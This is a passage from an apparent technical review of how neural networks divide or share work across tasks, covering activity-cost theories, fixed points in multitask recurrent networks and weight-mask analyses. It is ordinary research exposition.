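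This may also explain why the abstract representations in the 2023 study were robust to context-dependent tasks, since that network's input had about 190 dimensions.

A network can separate tasks while using the same units for them, by representing the tasks in perpendicular subspaces, which Johnston and Fusi also treat as implicit modules. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (2022) describes a similar arrangement as one of the rich solutions to conflicting tasks. In its simulations, lazy and rich solutions trade off learning speed against robustness.

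### The cost of activity

Individual units in an abstract representation can still mix variables, as u₁ and u₂ do in the earlier example. One theory of when units specialise applies to networks in which activity cannot be negative and large activity is penalised. ReLU units meet the first condition because they replace negative values with zero, and adding a penalty on squared activity during training meets the second.

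*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) analysed a linear network that must encode several variables and then recover them exactly. The network must keep its activity non-negative while minimising the average squared activity plus a penalty on the weights.

Suppose there are two variables, s₁ and s₂, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1. A separate code gives each variable its own unit:

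z₁ = s₁ + b and z₂ = s₂ + b

A mixed code uses the sum and the difference:

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 + b and z₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 + b

The bias b is a constant that raises the unit's lowest activity to zero. A larger bias would waste energy. When the variables average zero, a unit's average squared activity is its variance plus b². The two codes have the same total variance and the same weight energy, so the code with the smaller sum of squared biases uses less energy.

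| Combinations in the data | Code | Total variance | Sum of squared biases | Total cost of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | Separate | 1.33 | 2 | 3.33 |
| All nine | Mixed | 1.33 | 4 | 5.33 |
| Five, without the corners | Separate | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Five, without the corners | Mixed | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |

With all nine combinations, s₁ and s₂ are sometimes both −1, so their sum falls to −2 and the mixed unit needs a bias of √2. Without the four corners, the combinations in which both variables are nonzero, the sum never falls below −1, so a bias of 1/√2 is enough and mixing saves energy.

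Correlations also matter in the general case. After subtracting each variable's mean and, if necessary, reversing its sign so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest, the best code for two variables is separate if and only if

(min[w₁s₁ + w₂s₂])² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂. The minima run over the examples in the data, and the angle brackets denote an average. If the data include all four combinations of extreme values, the condition always holds, even when the variables are correlated. This is why the paper's title emphasises range over independence.

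Tasks with little in common, such as adding and detecting parity, can fail this condition. In the x-and-y network, the total and the parity of x are uncorrelated over the 81 pairs, but totals of 2 and 18 occur only when x is odd. A unit that carries only the total must have an average activity of at least 8, and a unit that carries half of the parity signal p needs about 0.44. The squares of these averages add up to 64.2. A single unit that carries the total minus half of p needs an average of only 7.56, whose square is 57.1. If the network had to output the total and p as numbers, its most efficient code would therefore mix them in at least one unit.

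The pattern also appears in nonlinear networks. Dorrell and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 25 hidden units on images with a single pixel on. The network had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in ("where") and its position within that region ("what"). With penalties on activity and weights, the hidden units split into two groups, one for each task. They stayed separate when a single corner was removed from the set of what-where combinations, but removing more combinations around that corner produced mixed units. Removing combinations along the diagonal did not produce mixed units, even when one example was removed from each corner.

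Rare combinations may matter less than the formula implies, because the formula assumes that the network recovers every example perfectly. In a dataset with four corners, one of which had a probability of 0.01, a weaker penalty on errors led the network to mix the variables and lose accuracy on the rare corner.

### Why negative activity changes the result

The argument for separate units depends on needing a bias to keep activity above zero. If activity can be negative, b can be 0 for every unit. Only the variances then remain in the table, and they sum to 1.33 for both codes with all nine combinations, or 0.8 with five. More generally, rotating a code leaves its total squared activity unchanged, so minimising that total does not favour aligning variables with single units.

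The weight penalty still favours perpendicular directions for different variables, because overlapping directions would require larger output weights to distinguish the variables. The theory therefore predicts that a network whose activity can be negative will represent each variable in its own subspace, but it doesn't predict that each variable will have its own units.

In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) trained linear networks with one hidden layer on data made from six independent variables. The networks developed units specific to single variables when they had non-negative activity, an activity penalty and a weight penalty, but removing any one of these left the units mixed. Without the weight penalty, a network can shrink its activity and compensate with larger weights. Because these experiments removed each constraint separately,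 they are better evidence about non-negativity than the comparison in the what-where study, which removed non-negativity and the energy penalties together.

An experimenter can also mistake specialised units for mixed ones. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal tracking three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit in their network represented one object. If an experimenter knew about only two of the objects, units for the third would appear to represent a mixture of those two.

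### Predictions for experiments

These theories predict different effects of changing the tasks, the network's size or its activation function (the rule that converts a unit's combined input into its activity). Some entries below are inferences from the theories' assumptions, because the original work did not test every case.

| Influence | Related tasks | Unrelated tasks | Larger network | Activation function |
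|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning speed | Share a pathway if one can serve them all | No advantage to sharing if no pathway can serve both | No direct effect if initial weights stay small | Derived for gated linear units; no special role for negative activity |
| Simultaneous performance | Separate if they need different values from one part at once | No conflict unless they share a part | More room for separate copies, but a reason to use them only if training requires simultaneous answers | No direct effect |
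| Task variables and context | Share directions for common variables; conflicting responses can produce specialised units | Use different directions if they depend on different variables | The dimension of the input matters, not just the number of units | Context-specific units are easiest to build if units can fall silent |
| Activity cost | Share units that carry a common variable | Separate units if all extreme combinations of their variables occur; otherwise possibly mixed | No direct effect once there are more units than variables | Non-negative units can specialise; if activity can be negative, only subspaces need separate |

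One test of the activity-cost account is to remove extreme combinations from the training data while keeping the tasks the same. If the account is right, specialised units should become mixed, and removing a similar number of examples from the middle should have less effect. A test of the learning-speed account is to vary the size of the initial weights while keeping the tasks and data the same. Large initial weights should reduce sharing, so the network should fail on combinations of inputs and outputs it was not trained on.

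Neither account's equations include the number of units. If larger networks separate their tasks more than smaller ones, this might be because the smaller networks had reached a resource limit, or because the scale of the initial weights changed.

Experiments that change the activation function need to ablate both single units and directions in activity space. Replacing ReLU with tanh, which allows negative activity, should make it harder to disrupt one task by ablating single units, but ablating directions should still work. The earlier ablation results from Saha and colleagues' tanh networks fit this prediction.

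## Recurrent networks trained on sets of cognitive tasks

Neuroscientists have designed many simple tasks for monkeys, such as looking towards a remembered spot or choosing the stronger of two signals. Researchers can train one recurrent network on a set of these tasks. Because they write the tasks themselves, they know in advance which ones require a memory, a comparison or a reversed response, and can check whether tasks that share a requirement also use some of the same parts of the network.

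### Clusters of units in a network trained on 20 tasks

In 2019, Yang and colleagues, who introduced fractional task variance, trained a network of 256 recurrent units on 20 tasks, mixed at random during training. The network received stimuli in two modalities, which could stand for motion and colour, along with a cue for the task and a fixation signal that in most tasks stayed on until it was time to respond. It answered with a direction on a circle. The correct answer was the direction of the stimulus in "Go" tasks, the opposite direction in "Anti" tasks, and the direction of the stronger of two stimuli in decision-making tasks. Other tasks added delays or required the network to match one stimulus to another. Training could change every connection, and the design did not divide the units into groups.

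"Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks" (Yang et al., 2019) measured how much each unit's activity varied across the stimuli of each of 20 tasks, then grouped units with similar profiles into about 15 clusters. Ablating one cluster at a time impaired performance on groups of related tasks. Ablating one cluster impaired the Anti tasks, and ablating two others impaired decisions about modality 1 and modality 2, respectively. The clusters therefore corresponded to processes that several tasks need, rather than to individual tasks.

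Two of the decision-making tasks relied on both task-specific and shared clusters. Both tasks present stimuli in two modalities, but the network must ignore modality 2 in the first task and modality 1 in the second. Some units' activity varied only in the first task, some only in the second, and some equally in both. Ablating the units specific to either task made the network fail that task but left the other intact, a double dissociation. Ablating the shared units impaired performance on every decision-making task.

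The connections suggest why. The two task-specific groups inhibit each other, and both excite the common group. Each task's cue also inhibits the other task's group, which keeps it silent. The common units receive input directly from both modalities, but only the relevant modality also reaches them through an active specific group. This resembles the common-sum layout, except that the task-specific parts come before the common part.

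Clusters did not appear in every network. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different activation functions, architectures, initial weights and penalties, and the activation function had the largest effect on clustering. More than 80% of networks with ReLU or softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) units had more than five clusters. About 80% of networks with tanh or rectified tanh units had two, the minimum the clustering method allowed.

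The activity-cost theory can explain the result for tanh units but not for rectified tanh units, whose activity cannot fall below zero. The comparison is also uneven because no standard recurrent network with either type of unit learned all 20 tasks, so the results for these units come only from a more complex, gated architecture.

### Fixed points and task periods

A cluster shows which units a group of tasks depends on, but not what computations those units perform. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo investigated these computations in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024) by studying how activity changes over time in networks trained on 15 of the tasks. They simplified each stimulus to two numbers, A sin θ and A cos θ, where θ is its direction and A its strength. They left out the five original tasks that present two stimuli at once in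 the same modality, because this format cannot represent both.

They divided each trial into periods during which the inputs stay constant, apart from noise. MemoryPro, the task of responding in the direction of a remembered stimulus, has four:

1. In the context period, the network receives the task cue and the fixation signal.
2. In the stimulus period, it also receives the stimulus.
3. In the memory period, the stimulus disappears.
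4. In the response period, the fixation signal turns off and the network must respond.

The state of the network is the list of all its units' activities at one moment. With constant inputs and no noise, the current state determines the next one. A fixed point is a state that doesn't change, or changes too slowly to matter within a trial. Nearby states move towards a fixed point if it is stable, and away from it in at least one direction if it is unstable.

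In a network trained only on MemoryPro, the state first settles at a stable fixed point. The stimulus pushes it away in a way that depends on θ. Once the stimulus disappears, the state settles on a ring of fixed points surrounding the first one. This ring is called a ring attractor because the state moves towards it from any side. Nothing pushes the state along the ring, so the state's position on the ring can store a direction. During the memory period, the ring lies in directions orthogonal to the output weights, which keeps the network from responding early. When the fixation signal turns off, the ring rotates into directions that affect the output, and the network responds.

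The inputs are identical in the context and memory periods, so the fixed points must be too. The state stays at the centre in one period and moves to the ring in the other only because it starts from a different place. A full description of a motif therefore has to include the starting state.

Driscoll and colleagues define a "dynamical motif" as the pattern of activity around a set of fixed points that carries out one computation. A ring attractor that stores a direction is one example.

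### Following a fixed point from one task to another

Finding a ring attractor in two tasks doesn't show that the tasks use the same one. Driscoll and colleagues tested this with input interpolation, which gradually changes one set of inputs into another:

u(α) = (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are the inputs for the two tasks, and α rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. At each step they locate the fixed points again. If the relevant fixed point moves smoothly and nearby states keep behaving the same way, they count it as one fixed point shared by both tasks. If it jumps, or changes from stable to unstable, a bifurcation has occurred and they treat the motifs as distinct.

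A made-up system with a single activity value, x, can show the difference. Suppose x changes at the rate

dx/dt = x − x³ + c

where c is the task cue, −1 for one task and +1 for the other. Each trial begins at x = −1. With c at −1, x settles at −1.32. As c rises in steps of 0.1, the resting value creeps up to −0.79 when c is 0.3. At 0.4 that fixed point has disappeared, and x travels all the way to 1.16. By contrast, if the rate were −x + c, the resting value would always equal c and would slide from −1 to 1 without a break.

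The test is simple in this system because there are at most three fixed points. A trained network can have hundreds of them, many left over from computations in other periods. Driscoll and colleagues usually followed the one closest to the network's state at the end of the period. This rule is sensible, but the test's result then depends partly on which fixed point the researcher considers relevant.

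### A memory that two tasks reuse

MemoryAnti is the same as MemoryPro except that the network must respond in the direction opposite to the stimulus. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on both tasks and interpolated between the two task cues in each period.

The two tasks diverged while the stimulus was on. For each intermediate cue, the network had two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. As the cue changed, the unstable point moved smoothly, and this small movement changed which stable point the network's state went to. Both tasks then used the same ring attractor during the memory and response periods.

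The position on the ring corresponded to the direction of the response. A stimulus at 90° in MemoryPro and a stimulus at 270° in MemoryAnti both require a response at 90°, so both put the network in the same part of the ring. The tasks reuse the ring in the sense used earlier, because it stores the same quantity in each task and has the same effect on the output. Activation patching could test this further. If an experimenter copied the memory-period state from a MemoryPro trial into a MemoryAnti trial, the network should respond in the direction stored in the copied state, without reversing it.

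Driscoll and colleagues tested whether small networks share motifs because they have too few units for two rings. They trained networks almost ten times as large, without noise in the inputs or the units, and these still shared motifs. This is evidence against a shortage of units as the cause, and it fits the learning-speed theory, in which sharing doesn't depend on network size. However, the result doesn't show whether larger networks share as much as small ones.

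Fixed points regularly persisted from one input to another, and tasks often shared them, but their arrangement differed between networks. A diagram of one network's fixed points is therefore a poor guide to the exact layout of another's, even when both networks reuse a memory.

### Sharing among 15 tasks

Testing every pair of cues by hand would take a long time with 15 tasks, so Driscoll and colleagues first measured how much each unit's activity varied in each period of each task. They arranged the results in a matrix with a row for each task period and a column for each unit. When they sorted similar rows and columns together, they found blocks in which one group of units varied strongly during one group of periods.

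The blocks corresponded more closely to the computation a period required than to the period's name. For example, responding involved two separate groups of units. The activity of one group varied when the network had to respond as soon as a stimulus appeared, and the activity of the other varied when it responded from memory.

The pattern was similar across 48 combinations of architecture, activation function and other settings, with three networks per combination. Trained networks resembled each other more than they resembled untrained ones, so the inputs and the design alone don't explain the blocks.

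Units formed sharply separated groups only in networks with non-negative activations. These included networks with rectified tanh units, which had mostly failed to form clusters in the 2019 study. The two results are hard to compare directly because Driscoll and colleagues measured sparsity instead of counting clusters and used a different kind of activity penalty. In tanh networks, similar task periods still had similar patterns of variance, but the groups did not align with single units.

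The matrix can be used to identify tasks that may share a motif, and interpolation can then test whether they do. ReactCategoryPro and ReactCategoryAnti both present two stimuli, one after the other. The network should respond if the stimuli lie in the same half of the circle in ReactCategoryPro, or in opposite halves in ReactCategoryAnti. In both tasks, the network must therefore first determine which half the first stimulus is in.

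The network used the same mechanism in both tasks to determine which half of the circle contained the stimulus. Its state began in nearly the same place and moved in nearly the same direction after the stimulus appeared. An unstable fixed point pushed the state away from the boundary between the two halves. When the input was interpolated between the two tasks' cues, this point moved smoothly and remained unstable. The state then settled at one of two stable points, which stored the half of the circle but not the exact angle. For tasks that need the exact angle later, the network instead used a ring attractor, which several of these tasks shared.

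DelayAnti and ReactPro gave the opposite result. DelayAnti requires a response away from the stimulus after a go signal, and ReactPro requires an immediate response towards it. Before the stimulus appeared, the states for the two tasks were far apart. After it appeared, they moved through mostly different subspaces, and interpolation produced a bifurcation in which the relevant fixed point jumped. This shows that tasks do not share motifs merely by being in the same network. But the two tasks differ in both the timing and the direction of the response, so the example can't show which difference caused the separation.

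Three tasks, ReactAnti and two matching tasks, each had at least one period that resembled no other. ReactAnti requires an immediate response away from the stimulus. The matching tasks require a response when a second stimulus has exactly the same direction as the first, or exactly the opposite one. The two category tasks shared a motif but the two matching tasks did not, although both pairs look about equally closely related from their descriptions. A verbal description of two tasks is therefore an unreliable guide to what they share.

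### What interpolation can miss

Driscoll and colleagues point out that a jump doesn't prove that two motifs are distinct, because another path between the inputs might have been smooth. The one-value system can illustrate this if it has a second input, k:

dx/dt = kx − x³ + c

Suppose k is 1 in both tasks. Raising c directly from −1 to 1 produces the jump described earlier. But an experimenter could instead lower k to −1, raise c, and then return k to 1. The resting value would then move continuously from −1.32 to −0.68, then to 0.68, and then to 1.32. The two endpoints would therefore look shared along this path, even though they look distinct along the direct one.

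Examining every path in a real network is impractical, so a smooth path is better evidence of sharing than a jump is of separation. Searching more widely would also make a smooth path less informative, since a long enough path might connect even unrelated fixed points.

Tasks could also have similar dynamics without sharing any fixed points. Driscoll and colleagues compared pairs of tasks by how close their starting states were and how similarly those states then evolved. By these measures, the pairs fell along a continuum from shared to not shared rather than into two distinct groups.

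One alternative is dynamical similarity analysis, which compares the rules by which activity changes from moment to moment. Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, tested it on networks trained on a combined task after different amounts of practice on its component tasks. They expected networks with more relevant practice to have dynamics closer to those of a network trained freely on the combined task. Dynamical similarity analysis ranked the networks as expected, but two measures that compare only the shape of the activity did not. Because the expected ranking came from the findings of Driscoll and colleagues, this is a test of the measures and not independent evidence for the motifs.

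### Ablating a motif

The earlier ablations impaired groups of related tasks. Driscoll and colleagues examined how ablation affects the fixed points by switching off clusters of units in a 128-unit network for whole trials and then locating the fixed points again.

One cluster mattered only for tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, ablating it barely changed the fixed points of the stimulus period, and the network's state still went to roughly the right place. In the response period, however, the ring no longer rotated into the directions that affect the output.

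Ablating a cluster that was active in the Anti tasks changed the fixed points in MemoryAnti but hardly changed those in MemoryPro. In the remaining examples, ablating the clusters for each modality, for storing a category or for storing an exact direction again mainly impaired the tasks that needed the corresponding motif.

These results show which step fails, which the variance matrix does not. However, the boundaries of the clusters are partly arbitrary, because the clustering method produces a tree of similarities and the researcher has to decide where to cut it. A motif may therefore extend beyond a cluster or occupy only part of it. For both kinds of memory, Driscoll and colleagues ablated two neighbouring clusters together.

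The tasks also make this kind of sharing likely, because they recombine a few requirements, such as remembering, categorising and reversing. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that the modular organisation of the motifs comes from this structure, though they think the way gradient descent changes the dynamics during training might also contribute.

### A bias towards simple solutions

*The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs* (Turner and Barak, 2023) used much simpler tasks to separate the effect of training from the structure of the tasks. In each task, the network receives pulses of varying strength and must produce a specified output between them. One task requires the network to hold one of two values, which requires two fixed points. Others require a repeating cycle, or a line or plane of fixed points that can store continuous quantities.

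Each task had its own input and output, with no cue, and the statistics of the inputs and outputs were the same for all tasks. The network was therefore free to use either the same internal states or different ones. Turner and Barak then varied what the network had to do with the outputs:

| Setting | Inputs in one trial | Target for the other task's output |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | One task | None, because training ignores this output |
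| Orthogonal | One task | Zero |
| Parallel | Both tasks, at random times | The correct answer for that task |

Thirty networks were trained on pairs of tasks in the gated and orthogonal settings. In the gated setting, when two tasks required the same kind of attractor, their attractors overlapped completely. Even a cycle and a pair of fixed points occupied the same region. A linear classifier usually failed to identify which of the two tasks a state came from. In the orthogonal setting, the attractors for the two tasks were separate.

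Two tasks that each require the network to remember "high" or "low" show why the settings differ. In the gated setting, two stable states are enough, because a pulse from either task can move the network to "high" or "low" and the other output doesn't matter. In the parallel setting, the network must remember both answers at once, so it needs four stable states, one for each combination. This supports the earlier prediction that tasks should separate when they need one part of the network to hold different values at the same time.

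Turner and Barak also traced how the attractors form. At the start of training, the network has one stable state, to which it returns after every pulse. As training strengthens the connections, this state becomes unstable and a pair of new fixed points appears. From then on, inputs from both tasks lead to the new fixed points. If these points are enough to solve both tasks, the error falls and training stops producing new ones. In the parallel setting, some error remains, so another pair appears later. Each of these steps is a bifurcation of the kind that Hazelden and Shea-Brown analysed.

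If this account is right, the number of unstable directions at the original state should grow with the number of tasks only when the tasks need separate attractors. Turner and Barak confirmed this with two to six tasks. The number rose in the orthogonal and parallel settings, but gated networks developed only one unstable direction however many tasks they learned.

They call this tendency the simplicity bias, but training does not always lead to the simpler solution. When they took networks with separate attractors from the orthogonal setting and retrained them in the gated setting with added noise, the attractors stayed separate. Training usually builds one attractor at a time and stops when the error is low. It does not seem to search for the simplest solution, so a network that starts with more attractors can keep them.

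Turner and Barak conclude that modularity may not emerge in recurrent networks without a specific incentive. Yang and colleagues had found clusters without trying to encourage them, but their tasks provided such incentives. All 20 tasks used the same outputs, and many required different responses to the same stimulus, so the network's internal states had to differ between tasks. Because the units' activity could not be negative, these different states could then produce separate groups of units.

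Tasks that share one attractor can still occupy different parts of it. Turner and Barak trained networks to store a value v and output a function of it, such as v, 1 − v or v⁴. They measured the difference between the positions two tasks used as 1 minus the Jaccard index. Tasks had similar positions when their functions were equally steep at each value of v, whether they rose or fell. For v between 0 and 1, the outputs v and 1 − v differ more than v and v⁴ do, with an average squared difference of 0.33 compared with 0.11. But v and 1 − v are equally steep everywhere, so they can use the same positions and differ only in the output weights. The function v⁴ is nearly flat near v = 0 and steep near v = 1, so it needs positions with a different spacing.

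When two tasks have separate outputs, a network can also reuse a memory for opposite responses by storing the same value for both tasks and reversing it afterwards. MemoryPro and MemoryAnti shared an output, and the network stored the response itself, making any reversal before storing it.

### Solving a memory task without a ring attractor

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, showed that networks can solve MemoryPro without a ring attractor. Finding one in each task that needs the same memory is therefore more surprising than it would be if every solution required it. They first trained 40 tanh networks on MemoryPro in the ordinary way, using ten random starting points for each of four scales of initial weights, and all of them developed the ring.

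They then trained a new network with an extra penalty:

total error = task error + λS

S measures how well a linear formula can predict an ordinary network's activity from the new network's activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The part of the activity that drives the output was removed before computing S, because that part must match in any two networks that give the right answers.

The penalty applies to predicting the old network from the new one, so the new network cannot escape it by keeping the ring and masking it with a large amount of irrelevant activity. A linear formula could still find the ring. A penalty on predicting the new network from the old one would allow this masking.

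The penalised network solved MemoryPro with activity that rotated during the memory period, rather than with a ring of fixed points. The direction in activity space that represented the remembered angle rotated too. The states for different angles kept their relative order, so the network could still recover the remembered angle when it had to respond. Qian and Pehlevan found similar alternatives for two other tasks, which required adding up a selected stream of inputs and remembering three binary values.

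Ordinary networks usually did better than the penalised ones under conditions like those in training. On MemoryPro, the first penalised network was significantly more accurate than the ordinary networks when noise was high and the memory period took up most of the trial, but much less accurate when the memory period was short. A second penalised network, trained to differ from both earlier ones, never did better than the ordinary networks and may simply have learned the task less well.

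Ordinary training therefore favours the ring, but the task does not require it. Two networks trained separately on two memory tasks would probably each develop a ring, so finding the same type of motif in both tasks is weak evidence that one network uses a single copy for both. Interpolation and ablation provide more specific evidence. Qian and Pehlevan trained each network on only one task, so their study does not show whether a network that learns many tasks could avoid fixed points as easily, or whether it would reuse a rotating memory.

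### Comparisons with recordings from monkeys

Yang and colleagues also compared their networks with neurons recorded in a monkey's prefrontal cortex during two tasks that each required attending to one feature of a stimulus and ignoring another. In networks that learned all the tasks together, the distribution of fractional task variance across units had three peaks, one for each of the two task-specific groups and one for the common group. The distribution for the monkey's neurons had one broad peak in the middle. Networks that learned the tasks one after another, with a method that protects connections important for earlier tasks, resembled the monkey more closely. Sharply separated groups may therefore depend on mixing the tasks during training.

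Neural recordings give more direct evidence that brains share subspaces across tasks. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, trained monkeys to switch between three tasks with overlapping components and recorded their neural activity. The same subspaces represented task-relevant information in several tasks, though each task engaged them differently. As in the artificial networks, a common code can serve several tasks without a separate group of neurons for each one. Recordings alone can't show whether the tasks depend on these subspaces.

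## Weight masks that isolate the connections each task needs

Ablating a unit removes all of its connections at once, so it can't show whether two tasks that need the unit also need the same connections. Csordás and colleagues developed a method that selects individual connections, and used it to test whether a network uses different connections for different operations and reuses the same connections when an operation recurs. Their networks separated different operations to some extent, but mostly failed to reuse connections for the same operation.

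### Shared units with separate connections

Suppose the x-and-y network has a unit just before the output, with one connection from the adding units and another from the parity units. The cue for task A silences the parity units, and the cue for task C silences the adding units. The unit then passes on the total in task A and the parity of x in task C. Ablating the unit ruins both tasks, but cutting one of its incoming connections ruins only one, because each task uses a different connection.

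Something similar can happen in an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores. The current input and the stored state can both drive the same gate, but through different connections.

### Training and testing a mask

A weight mask is a list of on/off settings, one for each connection. Csordás and colleagues find the mask for a task in five steps:

1. Train the network on all the tasks, then freeze its weights.
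2. Give each connection i an adjustable number lᵢ, which sets the probability that the connection stays on: pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−lᵢ)). Every probability starts at 0.9.
3. Run the network on examples of one task, switching each connection on or off at random according to its probability.
4. Adjust the numbers lᵢ, but not the weights, to reduce the task error plus α Σ lᵢ.
5. Keep the connections whose final probability exceeds 0.5 and remove the rest.

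The penalty in step 4 pushes every probability down, so a connection stays on only if performance on the task gets noticeably worse without it. The mask turns each connection fully on or off because a mask that could also scale connections might change what they compute.

If α is too small, the mask keeps connections that the task doesn't need, and two tasks appear to share more than they do. If α is too large, the mask discards connections the task needs. Csordás and colleagues chose α by training a mask on the full set of tasks, raising α until accuracy began to fall, and then lowering it slightly.

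Researchers test each mask in two ways. The first test keeps only the connections in task A's mask. The network should still perform task A, and if it fails at task B, then B must need something outside the mask. The second test uses the inverse mask, which removes A's connections and keeps all the others. If the network still performs task B, then B can do without A's connections.

### Adding and multiplying in one network

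The first experiment used the cued network described earlier, which adds or multiplies two-digit numbers. The two tasks have the same inputs and outputs, which encourages sharing. Csordás and colleagues trained a feedforward network, in which signals pass once from input to output, and an LSTM.

In both networks, the masks for the two operations shared more connections in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many connections as addition, so the Jaccard index could not exceed 1/3.8, or 0.26, even if multiplication used every connection that addition did.

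With only the addition connections left in, the feedforward network added even when the cue called for multiplication. The LSTM usually gave an answer that was neither the sum nor the product, which suggests the two operations were more entangled in it.

Each operation had connections of its own, but multiplication also depended on many of the connections that addition used. When Csordás and colleagues used an inverse mask to remove the addition connections from the feedforward network, its accuracy at multiplication fell from 100% to 69%. In the LSTM, it fell to 6%.

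### Adding twice in one network

In the second experiment, the network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output the last two digits of a + b and of c + d. Each sum had its own inputs and outputs, so the two sums couldn't share connections in the input and output layers, but they could have shared a single adder in the hidden layers.

A network can't use one adder for two sums at once, so the feedforward network received one pair of numbers at a time, with the other inputs set to zero. One version of the LSTM received both pairs together, and another received them one after the other.

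The masks for the two sums shared few connections, and the sums were nearly independent. The table gives accuracy in both experiments after removing the connections for one operation. Guessing would give about 1% accuracy on each sum.

| Network | Connections removed | Accuracy on that operation | Accuracy on the other operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward | Multiplication | 17% | 20% |
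| LSTM | Addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | Multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| Feedforward | a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | c + d | 21% | 92% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | c + d | 2% | 99% |

Two identical additions were thus easier to separate than an addition and a multiplication. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on whether tasks have the same inputs and outputs than on whether they require the same operation. The recurrent networks that reused a memory for MemoryPro and MemoryAnti fit this conclusion, since those tasks had the same inputs and outputs.

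To check whether the overlap was low only because the method couldn't detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues edited a trained feedforward network. They copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, so that the hidden layers processed both pairs in the same way. The masks for the two sums then coincided almost perfectly in the hidden layers, so the method can detect sharing. The result also shows that one set of hidden connections can do both sums, although training didn't produce that solution.

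They suggest that routing is the difficulty. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same code and then send each result to the right output. The same weights have to move the information and transform it, and training may produce a second adder more easily. The choice of tasks may also matter. In the simulations by Saxe and colleagues that produced a common code, training linked each input bank to several output banks. In the double-addition task, a and b never have to reach the output for c + d, so nothing forces the two pairs into the same code.

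When Csordás and colleagues removed one sum's connections from the hidden layers but left the input and output layers whole, the feedforward network still got about 90% of both sums right. They infer that the network contains several subnetworks that can each perform the task, though they could not fully explain the result. A mask keeps one sufficient set of connections, so low overlap between two masks doesn't rule out that the intact network uses one set for both sums.

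Csordás and colleagues also found that the amount of sharing depends on the network's size. Networks too small to learn their tasks well shared more connections, and the amount of sharing kept changing as they enlarged networks that were already big enough. They saw a similar effect when a network learned to recognise handwritten digits under one scrambling of the pixels after another. Only the first layer had to change between scramblings, yet the network reused less than 20% of its connections in later layers until it ran out of free ones.

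### Whether a mask finds a circuit or builds one

Choosing which connections to keep is itself a form of training. Suppose an untrained network has four parallel connections that carry an input x, with random strengths of 0.3, −0.8, 0.7 and 1.1. Together they deliver 1.3x. A mask that keeps only the first and third delivers exactly x. A mask could therefore create a working circuit that the intact network doesn't use.

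In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), masks trained on random, frozen weights reached up to 95.3% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits and 65.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) improved the method until a masked random network matched a trained one. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) used a separate mask on one random network for each of thousands of tasks. Each task has its own subnetwork, even though the network's weights were never trained. A mask that works for one task and fails on another is therefore weak evidence about what a network learned.

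Csordás and colleagues reply that they trained each mask on a subset of the examples the network had already learned, so the easiest way to reduce the error should be to keep the existing circuit. They also tested whether masks change what a network computes by masking only the early layers or only the late ones. If masking the early layers had changed how they encode information, the unmasked late layers should no longer be able to use their output. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case.

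The exception was the large feedforward network on double addition, which lost much more accuracy when its early layers were masked. A smaller version and the LSTM did not, so the double-addition result doesn't depend on the large network. The masks were also stable, with an average Jaccard index of 0.93 between pairs trained separately for the same task on networks that classify photographs.

The most useful control is the inverse mask, which tests the network without the selected connections. If a mask had assembled a circuit from unrelated parts, removing them would probably not ruin one task and spare the other. In double addition, removing the connections selected for one sum ruined that sum and spared the other. Masks can also be compared directly between trained and untrained networks. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) made this comparison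 for networks with two built-in modules and found that masks worked substantially better after training.

### Masks on compositional language

Csordás and colleagues then looked for reuse in tasks governed by explicit rules. One was SCAN, in which a network must translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as "JUMP JUMP". They trained an LSTM and a transformer on a random sample of all kinds of command, then trained masks on restricted sets. In one of these sets, "jump" appears only by itself, but other commands still show how words such as "twice" work.

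The masked networks did well on the restricted examples but much worse on the combinations left out, which the intact networks could handle. If the networks had applied one rule for "twice" to every verb, the restricted examples should have been enough for the mask to keep it. In the LSTM, the mask removed almost half of the connections into the output for "jump". This suggests the network had learned to recognise particular situations in which to produce that output.

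They found the same pattern with school mathematics problems, including differentiation and sorting. Masks trained on easy problems removed connections that harder problems of the same type needed. They could not interpret the size of the drop in performance on the hard set, because that set also contains some easy problems.

These experiments show that some connections serve only certain combinations, but they don't rule out reusable parts of the network, because Csordás and colleagues did not look for a subnetwork that carries out a single operation such as repeating an action. And the masked networks still handled the new combinations better than networks trained only on the restricted sets.

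In image classification, the same method found connections that mattered for only one class. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. In a small network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60%, while accuracy on the others barely changed. However, training without aeroplanes, for example, also rewards masks that stop the network from predicting "aeroplane", so the drop may overstate how many connections serve only that class.

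### Subnetworks for the parts of one task

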